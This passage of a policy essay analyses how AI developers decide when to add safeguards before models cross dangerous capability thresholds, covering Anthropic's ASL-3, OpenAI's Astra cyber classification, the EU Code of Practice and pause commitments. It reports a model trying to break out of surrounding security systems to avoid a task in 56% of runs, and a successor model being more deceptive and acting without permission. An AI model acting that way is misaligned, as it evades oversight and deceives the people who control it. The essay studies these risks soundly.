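Anthropic first used the rule to raise a model's safety level for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When it released the proxy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that February, the company had said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and it was already working on them. ASL-3 covers models that could substantially help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

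Three months later, Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models. In one of its trials, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stronger protection against theft of the weights and with classifiers that block dangerous requests about such weapons. It called the step provisional and left open relaxing the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

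OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and operate a virtual computer. The company treated it as High for biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had described in June how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding tests as its models approached that level. The safeguards for ChatGPT agent included training the model to refuse, automated monitoring of conversations, and action against users who broke the rules.

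Later evidence hasn't shown whether these precautions were necessary. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which used models from about the same time, was too small to rule out an important benefit for novices. The absence of a known attack doesn't settle the question either, because the precautions may have prevented one.

### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In line with its December plan, the company acted without waiting for definitive proof that the model had reached this level. It added monitoring and reserved some advanced security work for users it had vetted.

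Here the trend supported the precaution. By August, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and was considering a higher level for its successor. That doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but the precaution was at most a few months early. OpenAI also gained practice, and it reports strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since.

GPT-6 Astra provides the best evidence so far about the rule. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* emphasizes that this was a preliminary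 finding, not a classification.

OpenAI still acted on it by moving work on Astra into isolated environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, strengthening the protection of its weights, and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

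Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra with restricted cyber features. A small group of testers got access to its advanced security abilities first, and other defenders were to get access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra's training still didn't stop about one request in 12, OpenAI also relied on classifiers and monitoring.

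The precaution was right, but it came too late to avoid interrupting Astra's development. If the isolated training environments had a cost-loss ratio of 5%, a forecast of even a 10% chance of reaching Critical would have justified building them earlier.

Some dangers are harder to forecast from a proxy than capabilities are, as Astra and its successor show. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was the company's best-behaved model yet. It never tried to break into the surrounding security systems to avoid a difficult task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of runs. But Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI canceled its release. Safeguards against a model's own misconduct therefore need to allow for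 the planned model behaving worse than its proxy.

### Estimates and margins in the EU Code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to plan for higher levels of risk before their models reach them. They must divide most kinds of serious risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and describe in general terms the safeguards each tier would require. Measure 1.1(2)(c) covers the estimates, mentioned earlier, of when a company will reach a higher tier.

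A developer can get most of what it needs for the lead-time calculation from its planned safeguards and estimated dates. Suppose a company expects to reach the next tier in about a year but sees a 10% chance of reaching it within six months. If the safeguards take six months to build and the cost-loss ratio is 5%, the company should start building them now, because the 10% chance exceeds that ratio. The early end of the estimate matters more than the middle, so a probability distribution is more useful than a single date.

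Companies may base their estimates partly on surveys and forecasts made with other developers. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the European Commission has discussed this with the signatories and is considering industry-wide aggregate forecasts. Combining forecasts should reduce individual errors and would make one company's unusually late estimate easier to notice, but it would not correct an error that all the companies share.

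Measure 4.1 requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment;
- limitations of the assessment, such as weak elicitation or the poor record of similar assessments;
- failures of the safeguards, for example because someone gets around them.

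The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. In the invented example, the buffer of 1.2 on the logit scale allows only for improvement between tests. If the developer also expects gaps in its evaluations to make it underestimate the model's ability by 0.4 on that scale, the alert level should fall from 63% to 53%. To consider the track record of similar assessments, a company would also have to keep its forecasts alongside the results. NIST's second draft no longer recommends keeping them.

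Measure 4.2 goes further than NIST's advice to "consider" more safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, or a company can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, the company must take appropriate measures before going ahead. A credible forecast can therefore create a duty to act before any test has shown that the model is dangerous. However, it is debatable how likely a risk must be to become unacceptable before that outcome counts as "reasonably foreseeable".

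Before putting a model on the market, signatories must explain to the EU's AI Office their margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. They must also describe how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and what new safeguards they intend to add. The AI Office can then check whether the planned safeguards match the planned capabilities.

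### False alarms and lost benefits

With a 15% chance of crossing, preparation will prove unnecessary 85% of the time. Preparing is still justified under the cost-loss rule because the harm is so much larger than the cost, but the cost has to include everything users lose. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks that don't seem related to security. If such losses came to $100 million in the example, the total cost would be $150 million and the ratio of cost to harm would rise to 15%, so the case for acting at a 15% chance would be evenly balanced.

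Restrictions can increase the harm if they keep defenders from finding flaws before attackers do. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that it isn't a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few." This is a good reason to keep restrictions narrow and temporary, for example by giving vetted defenders access first. It applies less to securing the weights against theft, which takes nothing away from users.

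### Developers judging themselves

A company that wants to release a model can adjust its estimate of the cost of safeguards as easily as its estimate of the probability that the model will cross a capability threshold. The "cannot rule out" rule limits this freedom, but the company still decides what evidence is enough to rule out a capability. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* shows that final reviews at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI go mainly to the companies' own boards, councils and advisory groups.

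OpenAI has since proposed stricter internal checks based on safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as a longer-term aim.

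According to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. Senior leaders then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, invalidates the safety case. Everyone with a veto works for the company, although its internal oversight bodies would see the safety cases and auditors would have enough access to check them.

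The guidelines cover alignment training, isolation, monitoring, management and the investigation of incidents. Neither Bu's account nor The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions any requirement to forecast the model's capabilities at the end of the run. Yet isolation that contains a model at the start of training may not contain the stronger model it becomes. A safety case could address this by stating the highest level of capability its safeguards can contain and the probability that the run will exceed it. The dissenting report would be a natural place to challenge that probability.

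The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to the decision to release a model.

### Competition and the promise to pause

A developer that stops to build safeguards may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and the competitor's model may cause the same harm anyway. Competition therefore raises the cost of safeguards and reduces the harm they avert. In the example, if half of the harm would happen anyway, the cost-loss ratio rises from 5% to 10%, and a 15% chance of crossing still justifies acting. If four fifths of the harm would happen anyway, the ratio rises to 25%, and only the 41% estimate justifies acting.

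METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that early policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its own commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

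Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Companies with weaker protections would keep going and set the pace of development, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

This argument is reasonable for a long pause that nobody else joins, but much weaker for a short delay to finish a particular safeguard or secure the weights. The change also makes forecasts more important, because a company that may go ahead without its safeguards has to start on them early enough to have them ready. A company that always waits for its safeguards can learn late that it needs them and delay until they are ready.

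Companies have still accepted some delays since then. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, at a competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents. These examples suggest that a leading developer can withstand a pause of several weeks, but they provide little evidence about a year-long one.

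OpenAI wants common standards so that the more careful companies aren't at a disadvantage. Besides the shared limits on loss, it proposes requiring a company to prove its safeguards are adequate each time its models are about to exceed an agreed limit on capabilities. The company would need a forecast to know when that is. OpenAI hasn't settled how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.
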